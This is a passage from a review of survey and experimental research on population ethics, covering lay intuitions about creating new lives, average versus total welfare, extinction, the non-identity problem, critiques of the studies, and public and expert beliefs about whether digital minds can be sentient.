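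Many people's answers about the principle conflicted with those they had just given when comparing civilisations. In the happy group, 27% favoured the better average in the comparison but the better total when asked about the principle. In the unhappy group, 35% did the same.

The wording may explain part of the conflict. The abstract question drew attention to the new people and reminded participants whether their lives were worth living. The comparisons presented two complete civilisations and never mentioned adding anyone, so a participant might notice that the second was less miserable on average without noticing that it contained all the misery of the first and more.

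The researchers in Study 3d didn't point out the conflict to participants or ask which answer they wanted to keep. Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) did this in *Concrete Over Abstract*, in an experiment with 543 people on Prolific. They were studying reflective equilibrium, a method in which philosophers compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise either until they agree. Participants said which principles of population ethics they accepted and then judged specific cases. When a judgment conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, they could withdraw the principle, change the judgment or leave the conflict unresolved.

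Participants withdrew principles significantly more often than they changed their judgments about cases. People who had already judged the cases were less likely to endorse either of two versions of utilitarianism. The order of the tasks made no detectable difference to support for a person-affecting principle, or for the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

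This makes it harder to say what people would believe if they thought more. Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people, especially after careful reflection, might support a broadly totalist position, and their careful group did move in that direction. But people who reflect may also find that a principle conflicts with their judgment about a case, and Schoenegger and Grodeck found that they then tend to keep the judgment. If participants in Study 3d had done the same, many would have given up the sensible-sounding principle that extra suffering is bad and kept the judgment that 2,000 people in agony are better than 1,000.

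People also give up principles outside population ethics. When Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen let people resolve conflicts between principles of social choice and their own judgments, most abandoned the principle. People may therefore be giving up principles about population size because they are only weakly committed to abstract statements in general, rather than because they have thought about population size and decided that totals don't matter.

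## Would people give up benefits to existing people so that new people can exist?

When participants compared whole civilisations, nobody had to lose anything for the larger one to exist. But creating people usually takes resources that existing people could use. Money that a health service spends on fertility treatment can't go to its cancer patients, and digital minds would need electricity and hardware.

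In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) asked 115 British adults to divide a budget between two groups of people in 22 scenarios. In the last 12, one of the groups would exist only if the participant created it.

### How did the experiment work?

The budget was for improving health, which participants saw on a scale from 0 (the worst health they could imagine) to 100 (the best). Everyone in the scenarios lives for exactly 80 years. Each group has a size, a starting level of health and a multiplier, which is the number of health points each member gains from one unit of resources. This gain doesn't depend on the size of the group, so the spending works more like cleaning the air than buying medicine.

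In the first ten scenarios, both groups already existed, and participants had to choose between efficiency and equality. In the last twelve, participants could tick a box to create the second group, which would start at 0. If they left the box unticked, the existing group got the whole budget.

In one example, two million existing people have a health level of 10 and gain little from resources (a multiplier of 0.25). Five million possible people would gain four times as much from the same resources. The budget is 90. If the participant creates nobody, the existing people rise to 32.5. If the participant creates the five million and divides the budget so that everyone is equally healthy, all seven million have a health level of 26, so each existing person gives up 6.5 points for the others to exist.

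When new people were created, existing people missed out on an improvement but never ended up worse off than they started. Participants might have been less willing to take away health that people already had.

Participants created the second group in 769 of 1,380 scenarios, or about 56%. They did so more often when the new people would gain more from the resources. Nineteen participants always created the group, and six never did. Neither totalism nor averagism can explain why those six always refused, because every participant saw some scenarios in which creating the group would have raised both total and average health. The six may have been neutral about new people, put existing people first, or followed a simple rule to save effort.

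### What does the formula measure?

To find out which principles best fitted each person's choices, Allanson and Robson assumed that participants were trying to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$W = N^{\beta}\left(h_{EDE} - \tau\right), \qquad h_{EDE} = \left(\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\, h_j^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who exist, $n_j$ is the number in group $j$, and $h_j$ is their health. (The original formula also multiplies health by length of life, which makes no difference when everyone lives for 80 years.) Three parameters can differ from one participant to another:

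- **Inequality aversion ($\varepsilon$).** The term $h_{EDE}$ is the level of health that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Suppose half the population is at 70 and half at 40. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, $h_{EDE}$ is the ordinary average, 55. When $\varepsilon$ is 2, it is about 51, and as $\varepsilon$ grows it falls towards 40, the health of the worst off.
- **Total against average ($\beta$).** When $\beta$ is 1, the formula multiplies by the number of people, so population size counts in full. When $\beta$ is 0, $N^{\beta}$ equals 1 and size drops out.
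- **Critical level ($\tau$).** This is measured in points of health. When $\tau$ is 0, it has no effect.

The researchers estimated $\varepsilon$ from the first ten scenarios, where the population is fixed and the other two parameters make no difference. They then estimated $\beta$ and $\tau$ from the decisions about creation. They allowed for mistakes by assuming that people's answers scatter around the ones they would ideally give.

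The formula fitted the answers of 36 of the 115 participants no better than it would fit random answers, in most cases because of their decisions about creating new people. The researchers left these participants out, so the estimates describe only the other 79.

| | Average ($\beta = 0$) | In between | Total ($\beta = 1$) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level of zero | 1.3% | 5.1% | 39.2% | 45.6% |
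| Positive critical level | 20.3% | 10.1% | 24.1% | 54.4% |
| All | 21.5% | 15.2% | 63.3% | 100% |

The largest group, 31 people, cared about totals and had a critical level of zero. The sample was small, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Among people with a positive critical level, the average was 19.4. The journal version, *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026), reports the same main figures.

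All but one of the 79 participants were averse to inequality, and most were extremely averse, with a median $\varepsilon$ of 31.10. In more than half of the cases where one group gained four times as much from resources as the other, participants gave the group that gained less at least 80% of the budget. Giving it 80% would make the two groups equally healthy. The screen showed each group's health as the height of a bar, so some participants may simply have made the bars level.

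### Two million new people

Suppose a government can either raise two million existing people from 70 to 90, or leave them at 70 and spend the money so that two million new people live at 40.

| Rule | Create nobody | Create two million | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 180 | 220 | Create |
| Plain average | 90 | 55 | Don't create |
| Total with a critical level of 50 | 80 | 20 | Don't create |
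| "Total" with the median inequality aversion | 180 | 164 | Don't create |

(The totals are in millions of points.)

The last row uses the formula with $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, the values for the largest group of participants. With $\varepsilon$ at its median of 31.10, having half the population at 70 and half at 40 is as good as having everyone at 40.9. Multiplying by the population of four (in millions) gives 164, which is less than the 180 from helping the existing people. So the median inequality aversion reverses the totalist ranking, even for someone with no critical level.

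The verdict changes when $\varepsilon$ is about 6.5, and at least half of the 79 participants had values far above that. But it also depends on how healthy the new people would be. If their health level were 45 instead of 40, creating them would come out slightly ahead, by 184 to 180.

### Were the totalists really totalists?

In this formula, "total" means the number of people multiplied by a score that, for most participants, is close to the health of the worst off. So the 63.3% figure doesn't show that most people would create new lives whenever doing so raised the sum.

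Allanson and Robson illustrate this with four imaginary policies. They used each participant's estimated parameters to predict which policy that person would choose.

| Policy | Health of each person | Total health | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 100 | 120 | 0% |
| B | 40, 60 | 100 | 7.6% |
| C | 40, 60, 50 | 150 | 92.4% |
| D | 40, 60, 50, 10 | 160 | 0% |

Policy D adds one person at 10 to policy C without making anyone else worse off. It has the highest total health, but the formula predicts that nobody would choose it. With the median inequality aversion and no critical level, adding this person cuts the score from about 124 to 42.

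Support for C over B isn't evidence for totalism either. The third person is healthier than the worst-off person in B, so C gets a slightly higher score even when $\beta$ is 0 and population size doesn't count.

The formula also has an odd consequence for small additions. With 1,000 people at 70, the median $\varepsilon$ and a critical level of zero, adding one person at 50 lowers the score from 70,000 to about 63,000, but adding 1,000 people at 50 raises it to about 102,000. It's hard to see why adding one such person should make things worse when adding a thousand makes them much better. In the experiment, neither group was ever more than five times the size of the other, so we can't tell from the choices how participants would judge much smaller or larger additions.

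For the same reason, we can't learn much from the paper's calculation that 53% would reject the Repugnant Conclusion. The researchers calculated whether adding enough people at health 1 to policy D would make it the best policy, rather than asking participants about the conclusion. Under the formula, it always would for anyone with a $\beta$ above 0 and a critical level below 1, so the calculation mostly restates the earlier estimates.

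At the end, the researchers asked participants directly for their critical level, the minimum health a person would need for them to bring that person into existence. The average answer was 48, and only about 4% answered below 10, although the formula-based estimate was zero for 46% of participants. Inequality aversion may explain part of the gap, because it already counts heavily against creating people in poor health. But the stated and estimated levels were only weakly related across the 115 participants, so neither is a precise measure of what people think.

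### Did participants put existing people first?

The experiment can't show whether people would make this trade, because its formula doesn't distinguish people who existed at the start from people the participant created. A participant who gives less weight to new people will instead look like an averagist or someone with a positive critical level.

Someone who adds up health but gives new people half weight, as in Dasgupta's view, would be indifferent between creating and helping in the two-million example. To this person, creation is worth 140 for the existing people plus 40 for the new ones, and helping is worth 180. If the new people were any less healthy, this person would refuse to create them, and the researchers would see only the refusal, not the half weight this person gives to new people.

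The health scale also makes positive critical levels hard to interpret, because its zero is the worst health imaginable, and many people would think a whole life in that state is worse than no life. A totalist who puts the neutral level at 20 on this scale should refuse to create people below 20, and so would appear to have a critical level of 20. The average among participants with positive critical levels was close to 20. These participants may therefore have required only that new lives be good for the people living them, which is compatible with totalism.

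The experiment also doesn't test the procreation asymmetry, since no life had a score below zero and participants weren't told which lives were bad. It covered only health, and people may care more about equality when they allocate medical resources than when they consider happiness in general.

### Future patients and fertility treatment

Health services have to decide whether to count benefits to people who don't exist yet. Luyten, Verbeke and Schokkaert (2022), in *To be or not to be*, recommend counting benefits to "necessary" future lives, which will exist whatever the service does, but not to "potential" lives, whose existence depends on its choices.

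People often use "future generations" to mean both people who will exist anyway and people who will exist only if we make certain choices. If a city replaces its lead pipes, children born in twenty years will be healthier, and most of them would presumably have been born anyway. If a health service pays for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), some children will exist who otherwise wouldn't. Someone can care a great deal about the first group but give no weight to creating the second.

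According to Luyten and colleagues, official guidelines imply that evaluators should count both, but evaluators don't do so consistently. Luyten and colleagues propose a rule for evaluators that applies something close to the intuition of neutrality to health budgets. They defend it because it gives intuitive answers, but it isn't a finding about the public.

The participants in the budget experiment didn't follow the rule. Someone who gave potential lives no value would have left the box unticked whenever ticking it would leave existing people with less, but only six people always left it unticked. This is some evidence that the rule doesn't describe what people think. However, the box was the main new feature of the last twelve scenarios, and some participants may have ticked it because they felt they were supposed to.

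Surveys on fertility treatment deal with a more familiar choice. *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology* reports on more than 6,000 people in six European countries, who generally favoured public funding for IVF. They also overestimated how often it works, which may have increased their support. The fertility charity PET found majority support for state funding in the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. Botha, Donnolley and colleagues (2019), in *Societal preferences for fertility treatment in Australia*, set out to measure how much Australians would pay for treatment through their taxes.

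Taxes are a cost to existing people, so asking whether people would pay tax to fund fertility treatment comes closer to the trade-off than asking whether they support it in general. But the treatment also helps existing people who want a child. A taxpayer may want to help them for the same reason as any other patient, without thinking that it's good for the child to exist. A survey would have to separate these motives before its results could count for or against neutrality.

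There seems to be no published survey in which people choose between a given number of births through IVF and a given benefit to other patients. Even that comparison would need care, since respondents might favour the patients because they are seriously ill rather than because they already exist.

### How bad is it to lose the whole future?

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment of Parfit's to find out how much people care about the second loss. Participants compared three outcomes:

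- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe kills 80% of people.
- A catastrophe kills everyone.

Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. In a world of eight billion people, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore think the first difference is much greater. To think the second is greater, a person must give great weight to something else that extinction destroys. The researchers describe such a person as finding extinction uniquely bad.

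The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to one of five versions of the study.

| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
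| The long future would be far better than today | 77% | 67% |

Without extra information, most participants thought the deaths of the first 80% of humanity were worse than the further step to extinction. Reminding participants of the long future roughly doubled the share who disagreed. When told that humanity would otherwise enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, about three quarters of participants in Britain and two thirds in the United States thought the step to extinction was worse.

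This is the strongest evidence so far that many people think the loss of possible people can outweigh enormous harm to existing ones. The later generations are possible people because extinction would prevent them from ever living. If the deaths all count equally, a participant who found extinction uniquely bad must have thought that losing the future was worse than 4.8 billion extra deaths.

But the version with the wonderful future also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Someone could think that would be a terrible loss without thinking it good to create any particular happy person. The reminder had a smaller effect and didn't mention knowledge or culture, but it also didn't say that the future would be good.

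In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, only slightly above the midpoint. Agreement correlated only weakly with thinking extinction is bad (0.22), while expecting a good future correlated with it much more strongly (0.51). So people may value a good future for humanity as a whole more than they value each extra life in it.

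The version about sterility is closer to the question of creating people, since nobody dies. Fewer than half of participants found complete sterility uniquely bad, and in the United States the difference from the original version could have been due to chance. But existing people still suffer in this version, because those who want children can't have them.

These answers are all judgments of outcomes, and participants might have hesitated over what they imply for action. If going from 80% of people dead to extinction is worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead, and people weigh risks by their average result, then a catastrophe certain to kill 80% is better than an even chance of extinction or no catastrophe. Nobody asked participants whether they would accept the certain deaths of billions of people to avoid that gamble.

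### Do people prioritise preventing extinction?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues as priorities for society. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. When an earlier sample of 185 Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. People seem to give preventing extinction much lower priority when it competes with present needs.

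A lack of concern for possible people can't by itself explain the low ranking, because extinction in the next century would also kill many people who are alive today. The median American in these surveys thought there was about a 5% chance of it happening. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of an immediate catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to 400 million deaths on average, without counting any future people.

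The experiments also suggest that people don't calculate these priorities. In one experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for human extinction, with a median of 9.5%, compared with 20% among the others. But they didn't give preventing extinction any higher priority over issues such as healthcare and education than the others did. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rigorously examine people's moral preferences towards existing people.

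### Has anyone changed only who gets the benefit?

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether ordinary people prioritize existing people over new ones. A direct test would have to keep the amount of welfare fixed and change only whether it goes to existing people or to new ones.

The closest studies concern the Zika virus, which can cause severe brain abnormalities in a baby whose mother catches it during pregnancy. Controlling mosquitoes protects children who will be conceived anyway. Contraception lets women wait until the danger has passed and then have a different child, as in McMahan's example. Both measures can lead to the same number of healthy children, but only mosquito control makes particular children better off than they would have been.

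In *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2017) use the case of an eight-year-old with cancer to explain why this might matter. Suppose a health service can either cure the child or use genetic testing of embryos to ensure that some couple has a child who won't get cancer at eight. Many people would think there is extra reason to cure the existing child, even though each option avoids one case of cancer.

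In a survey of 93 Americans, participants generally preferred mosquito control to contraception, but the difference between the two groups of children didn't seem to influence them much. Mosquito control has other attractions, and some people object to contraception.

Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues therefore asked 763 people for their reasons in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (2019). Most again preferred mosquito control, but 66% of those who did said they hadn't been influenced by which children would exist, as did 95% of those who preferred contraception. The respondents had volunteered through *Aeon*, an online magazine. Half had a graduate degree and 47% had studied philosophy at university, so they may have found the distinction easier to grasp than most people would.

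These results suggest that people don't much mind whether a health benefit goes to a particular future child or to a different child born in its place. They don't show how people would weigh an additional child against someone already alive, because both Zika measures are about children not yet conceived, and neither necessarily increases the number born.

A direct test could reuse the choice between raising 1,000 existing people by 10 points each and creating 200 people at +50, which add equal amounts of welfare. Researchers could ask participants how many people at +50 would have to be created for the two options to seem equally good. A participant who answered 200 would be giving new people's welfare full weight, and one who answered 400 would be giving it half. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people would say that no number is enough.

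Another group of participants could choose between the same 200 new lives and the same benefit to 1,000 people who will be born next century whatever anyone decides. If participants demand the same number of new lives in both versions, they are reluctant to give up benefits for the sake of creating people. If they demand more when the benefit would go to people alive today, they are also giving priority to people who already exist. If participants follow the rule that Luyten and colleagues propose, no number of new lives will be enough for them in either version.

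## How far can these survey answers be trusted?

Most of the experiments on new people and population size come from one paper, so The Unjournal's review of it matters. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025) reports that Bruers rated the paper highly and that a second evaluator, an anonymous experimental economist, was moderately favourable. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) praises the experiments' design but objects that their utilitarian framework leaves out much of what makes a life go well.

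### Did the questions make sense to people?

The anonymous evaluator mainly worries that participants had to answer as if welfare could be measured and added up. Reinstein quotes the evaluator asking whether the answers are "meaningful moral intuitions or merely random behavior".

The answers can't be mostly random. Random answers on a seven-point scale would average about 4 in every version of a question, but participants rated adding a happy person to an empty world far above 4 and adding an unhappy one far below it. In Study 2b, participants could also say that a question made no sense to them, and over 98% found the questions sensible.

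That doesn't fully answer the objection, since someone can think it makes sense to ask whether one world is better than another but not think that a world's value is a sum of welfare. Caviola and colleagues also concede that the extra option may not have suited people who think two worlds can't be ranked precisely. Such people may still think the question is meaningful.

Participants had much more trouble with totals than with averages. In Study 3b, 80% could tell which civilisation had the higher or lower average, but only 47% saw that 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40 have the same total happiness. More than a third gave the totals as 60 and 40, apparently because they didn't multiply by the number of people. Anyone who makes this mistake will think that the smaller happy civilisation has both the better average and the better total, so we can't tell from their choice whether they care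 more about the average or the total.

Participants who got every calculation right also tended to prefer the better average, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers asked for the calculations only after the choice, so even these participants may not have had the totals in mind when they chose.

Caviola and colleagues accept that people value more than happiness. Someone might think that Van Gogh's life was worth living because of his art, even if he suffered more than he enjoyed. But valuing other things can't explain why participants wanted more happy people than unhappy ones before they judged a world worth having. If they assumed that lives contain other good things, they should have been satisfied with less happiness.

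The objection is weaker against Spears, whose first study used no welfare scale and did not ask participants to add anything up. Participants could say that a child's happiness was ethically irrelevant, but most said it counted in favour.

### Can people judge choices they have never faced?

Nobody has experience of choosing between populations, and participants earned nothing extra for a well-considered answer. The anonymous evaluator therefore suspects that some of them gave the answers they thought were expected.

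The evaluator seems too generous in saying that this problem affects the level of the answers but not the differences between versions of a question. If people feel they ought to say nice things about happy newcomers, they will rate the happy version higher than the unhappy one. The objection is weaker against results for which there is no obvious polite answer. For example, it's hard to think of a social norm that would make people welcome a happy newcomer more warmly to an empty world than to a full one.

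The evaluator also says it is a statistical fallacy to report the average answer as what "people believe", because when views conflict, nobody may hold the average one. The criticism is fair, and Reinstein thinks further analysis of the existing data could easily address it, for example by reporting medians and the full spread of answers. Two other studies avoid the problem. Spears reported the share of people giving each combination of answers, and Allanson and Robson estimated each person's principles separately. But Allanson and Robson's formula did not fit almost a third of their participants, so that study gives some support to the worry about random answers.

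Another complaint is that some of the studies were too small to show that two groups did not differ. This matters most for the finding that adding a happy person improves a world as much as adding an unhappy person worsens it, because the full-world version of Study 2b could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two effects.

### Would other options change the answers?

Bruers has a different reason for doubting that people lack the asymmetry intuition. He expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between, and thinks they might hold the asymmetry more strongly when it helps them avoid something like the Repugnant Conclusion.

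The worked example from the beginning shows how this could happen. World A has 1,000 people at +50. In world B, the same people are at +51 and 200 more are at +20. In world C, all 1,200 are at +50. Someone who sees only A and B may well choose B. If C is also available, they may notice that C is better than B but doubt that C is better than A, and so choose A.

Economists usually treat that kind of switch as irrational, because they assume the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. But Spears points out that leading defenders of the asymmetry, including Frick and Roberts, reject this assumption. So if participants changed their minds when C appeared, they might have been following a considered view rather than just being confused.

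Researchers could show some participants only worlds A and B, and others all three. Bruers would also tell participants about the unwelcome conclusions each choice can lead to, and see whether their preferences change.

### Who answered the questions?

Nearly all the participants were Americans who do online surveys for money. For eight of their nine studies, Caviola and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks and had an approval rate above 96%. These requirements help keep out careless workers, but they also mean the participants were unusually experienced at answering surveys. The average age ranged from 33 to 40.

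In Study 1a, liberals wanted a somewhat larger share of happy people than conservatives did, so a sample with too many liberals would exaggerate the surplus of happiness that Americans require.

Among the studies that directly asked about creating people, only Allanson and Robson's budget experiment took place in Britain. Answers can differ considerably between countries. In the extinction surveys by Schubert and colleagues, which covered Britain and the United States, participants in Britain were much more likely than Americans to find universal sterility uniquely bad.

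Evidence from outside the West covers related questions, not this one. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,619 people in seven countries, including Japan, India and South Africa, about duties to future generations. Respondents in every country strongly supported principles about avoiding harm and ensuring survival, but support for principles about fairness between generations varied more between countries. In the emerging economies, respondents were younger and more urban than the general population.

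We can't tell from these answers whether people in India or Japan think it good to create a happy person, because someone can accept strong duties to future generations without caring how many people will be in them. Respondents also tended to rate most of the twelve principles as good, so it is risky to rely on questions that ask people to endorse an abstract principle.

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports another survey, about priorities for improving wellbeing. That is also a different question from whether to create people.

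The anonymous evaluator would like researchers to repeat Study 2a around the world and check whether people's approval of adding a person who is neither happy nor unhappy depends on living conditions in their country. Reinstein searched for follow-up work and found none. The closest to a replication may be the question about civilisations of one billion and ten billion people, which different researchers asked in almost the same form, with similar results.

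### What happened to people who rejected the premises?

Across the nine studies, Caviola and colleagues excluded 585 of 4,776 participants, or about 12%. The share ranged from 2% in Study 1c to 26% in Study 3c. Some of those excluded had failed an attention check, but others had refused to accept what the researchers asked them to assume. The anonymous evaluator says that excluding the second group makes the remaining answers easier to interpret but removes people who may have had good reasons to object.

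In Study 3d, the researchers left out 67 people who didn't accept that lives below zero are not worth living. Some of them may believe that every life is worth living, which is a moral view rather than a misunderstanding. Someone with that view would probably prefer a miserable civilisation of 2,000 people to one of 1,000, as the average participant did, so leaving these people out should have weakened that result, if anything. The researchers found the same pattern when they included everyone.

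Another problem is that some participants seem to have misunderstood the scale. Study 3c excluded 159 people who gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards how someone at zero would feel, and 96 of them thought that such a person would be extremely unhappy. They may have thought the scale ran from 0 to 100, with 50 as the neutral level. On that reading, a billion people at +50 have lives that are neither good nor bad, so it makes sense to prefer 1,000 people at +100.

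The results of Study 3c were similar with and without the participants who mistook 50 for the neutral point on the scale. But the researchers excluded nobody for this mistake in Study 3b, where participants chose between people at +60 and people at +40. Anyone who made it would have seen lives at +40 as slightly bad. Some of the preference for the better average in that study may therefore come from misreading the scale, even among participants who got the arithmetic right.

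Exclusions also matter for anyone who wants to predict public opinion. People who reject a researcher's assumptions can still vote.

### Do careful answers deserve more trust?

If people's first reactions are unreliable, we could give more weight to what they say after thinking. Spears defends this with a principle from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that we can rely on automatic moral reactions to problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for. Greene argues that we should rely more on deliberate reasoning for unfamiliar problems, because nothing has trained our automatic reactions to them and it would be a "cognitive miracle" if those reactions were reliably good.

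Spears argues that population ethics is clearly unfamiliar in this sense. People have only recently been able to make policies that greatly affect the size of the human population or the risk of extinction. So if the asymmetry is an automatic reaction that weakens when people reflect, Greene's principle gives us a reason to abandon it.

The argument depends on whether reflection weakens the asymmetry, which Spears's experiments made plausible but didn't establish. It also depends on whether the question was unfamiliar. Participants judged whether a couple should have a third child, rather than a question of population policy, and people have always made that kind of decision. Spears could reply that evolution shaped us to have children, not to judge whether a child's happiness is a moral reason to have it. Still, a choice between civilisations of billions is much more clearly unfamiliar.

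It's also doubtful that the researchers' prompts produced *moral* reflection. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of arithmetic problems, and someone who has just solved three of them may treat the next question as another calculation. In Study 3c, participants had to multiply to find the totals, so those told to think hard may have given totals more weight simply because they did the multiplication. This explanation is less convincing for Spears's Study 2, which required no multiplication because it involved one child and one rung of a ladder.

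When Schoenegger and Grodeck showed people that their principles conflicted with their judgments about cases, people more often gave up the principle than the judgment. Reflection therefore doesn't always favour general principles, and what people believe after reflecting may depend on how a researcher gets them to reflect.

Even perfect evidence about reflection wouldn't settle the moral question. Spears acknowledges, following the philosopher Regina Rini, that facts about how people think can't show what is right without a moral premise. Greene's principle is such a premise, and a philosopher who thinks that all moral reasoning starts from immediate reactions could reject it while accepting all of Spears's results.

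### Are ordinary people's intuitions evidence in ethics?

In *the psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the paper by Caviola and colleagues, one commenter was tempted by the idea that philosophers should move their views towards those of the public, on the grounds that so many people can't be wrong. But the commenter noted that the average participant's views seemed inconsistent, and some of them implausible. One of the researchers replied that working out what the results mean for ethics would take a separate project, ideally led by philosophers.

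The paper calls its investigation "purely descriptive" and warns against drawing moral conclusions directly from participants' answers. The anonymous evaluator agrees that such studies can't settle moral questions, and also thinks Study 3d shows the danger of basing policy on abstract calculations about whole populations. But the participants who preferred 2,000 people in agony to 1,000 weren't misled by adding up the suffering, since that would have favored the smaller population.

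The surveys can still contribute to ethics without proving anyone right, by testing philosophers' appeals to common sense.

Psychology might also show that some intuitions come from unreliable habits of thought. Caviola and colleagues suspect, for instance, that people judge a population as if it were a single life. If that is why participants accepted extra people at −90, we have a good reason to discount the judgment. But we would need independent evidence of the mistake. Otherwise, philosophers could dismiss any intuition they disliked by guessing that it came from faulty reasoning.

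Some philosophers would go further and use public opinion in reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree. *Reflective Equilibrium* defends a modest version of this. The case for consulting the public seems strongest when a whole society has to live with the decision, but the fairness of consulting people doesn't make their intuitions more likely to be true.

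### Which findings rest on more than one design?

A result is more trustworthy when it appears in studies with different weaknesses. Repeating the same question can show that the first result wasn't a fluke, but any flaw in the wording will affect both studies.

| Finding | Support |
|---|---|
| Most people give some value to new happy lives | Several designs: the undecided couple, one added person, comparisons of small civilisations and the budget experiment |
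| People care about average welfare as well as the total | Several designs: choices about income, choices about happiness and the budget experiment |
| People give suffering more weight than happiness | Several designs, but they disagree about how much more |
| People don't want a happy civilisation of one billion to be ten times larger | Two surveys with almost the same question |
| A happy newcomer improves a world as much as an unhappy one worsens it | Two experiments with the same question |
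| People require a surplus of happiness even when suffering is no more intense | One experiment |
| People prefer a miserable civilisation with extra suffering people if its average is better | One experiment |

The first two findings have the broadest support and are the only ones in the table with evidence from outside the United States. That evidence comes from the 115 British adults in the budget experiment, who made decisions about health.

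## Do people believe digital minds can be happy, and do they want them created?

In the population experiments, researchers told participants that the people in an imagined world were happy, and most participants accepted this. But someone told about a happy digital mind may doubt that a computer can feel anything. That person could, without contradiction, think a blissful new human improves the world and see no value in a blissful new computer system.

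The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has asked Americans about digital minds since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Sentience usually means the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain, so a digital mind has to be sentient to be happy. Across one round in 2021 and two in 2023, 3,500 people took part. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. The median guess was that sentient AI was five years away.

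The newest published results are from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,099 people from panels that closely matched the US population with 1,510 people from Prolific.

| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Think sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Think it doesn't exist yet | 45% | 64% |
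| Not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Think sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Think it is impossible | 25% | 25% |
| Not sure whether it is possible | 40% | 34% |
| Support a ban on developing it | 66% | 57% |

Only a quarter of the national sample ruled out sentient AI, and the most common answer was "not sure". Most people had little relevant experience, since only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. That share is surely much higher now, and opinions may have changed too. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another round of the survey in 2025, but the institute doesn't seem to have published the results.

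The gap between the two samples is also a reason for caution about the population experiments, several of which used Prolific. Prolific participants were more liberal and less religious than the national sample, and they showed less moral concern for AI. But differences in background explained little of the gap in attitudes, so reweighting the answers probably wouldn't remove it.

### How far apart are the public and the experts?

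In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a podcast interview, the psychologist Lucius Caviola said that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. He didn't name the study or give the question's wording. Experts were far more confident. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting, and their median answer was 90%.

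These figures measure different things, because 23% is a share of people and 90% is a probability. *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025) asked experts "How likely is it that digital minds are possible in principle?", and they answered with a number from 0 to 100. A member of the public who put the chance at 40% would probably not answer "yes" if asked simply whether AI consciousness is possible.

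Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample may also overrepresent people who find digital minds plausible, since people who think such minds are impossible have less reason to study them. But the experts had to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which should have lowered their estimates.

Most of the difference between ordinary people and experts disappeared when researchers asked ordinary people for a probability too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median member of the public gave a 60% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2100, and the median AI researcher gave 70%. Caviola and Saad's experts gave a 65% chance of digital minds by the same date.

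But members of the public disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at 24% or lower, and another quarter at 95% or higher. The survey's definition of subjective experience also included seeing and hearing, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may be more sceptical when a definition emphasises pleasure and pain, the experiences that matter for happiness.

Surveys about existing chatbots seem to conflict as well. Clara Colombatto's study found that 67% of Americans attribute some consciousness to systems like ChatGPT, and she said in a University of Waterloo announcement that for most of the public, "AI consciousness is already a reality". Caviola doesn't dispute the data, but points out that on a scale from "none" to "a great deal", anyone slightly unsure will choose a point just above the bottom. That person counts towards the 67% even if they think ChatGPT almost certainly feels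 nothing.

### What would convince people that a machine has feelings?

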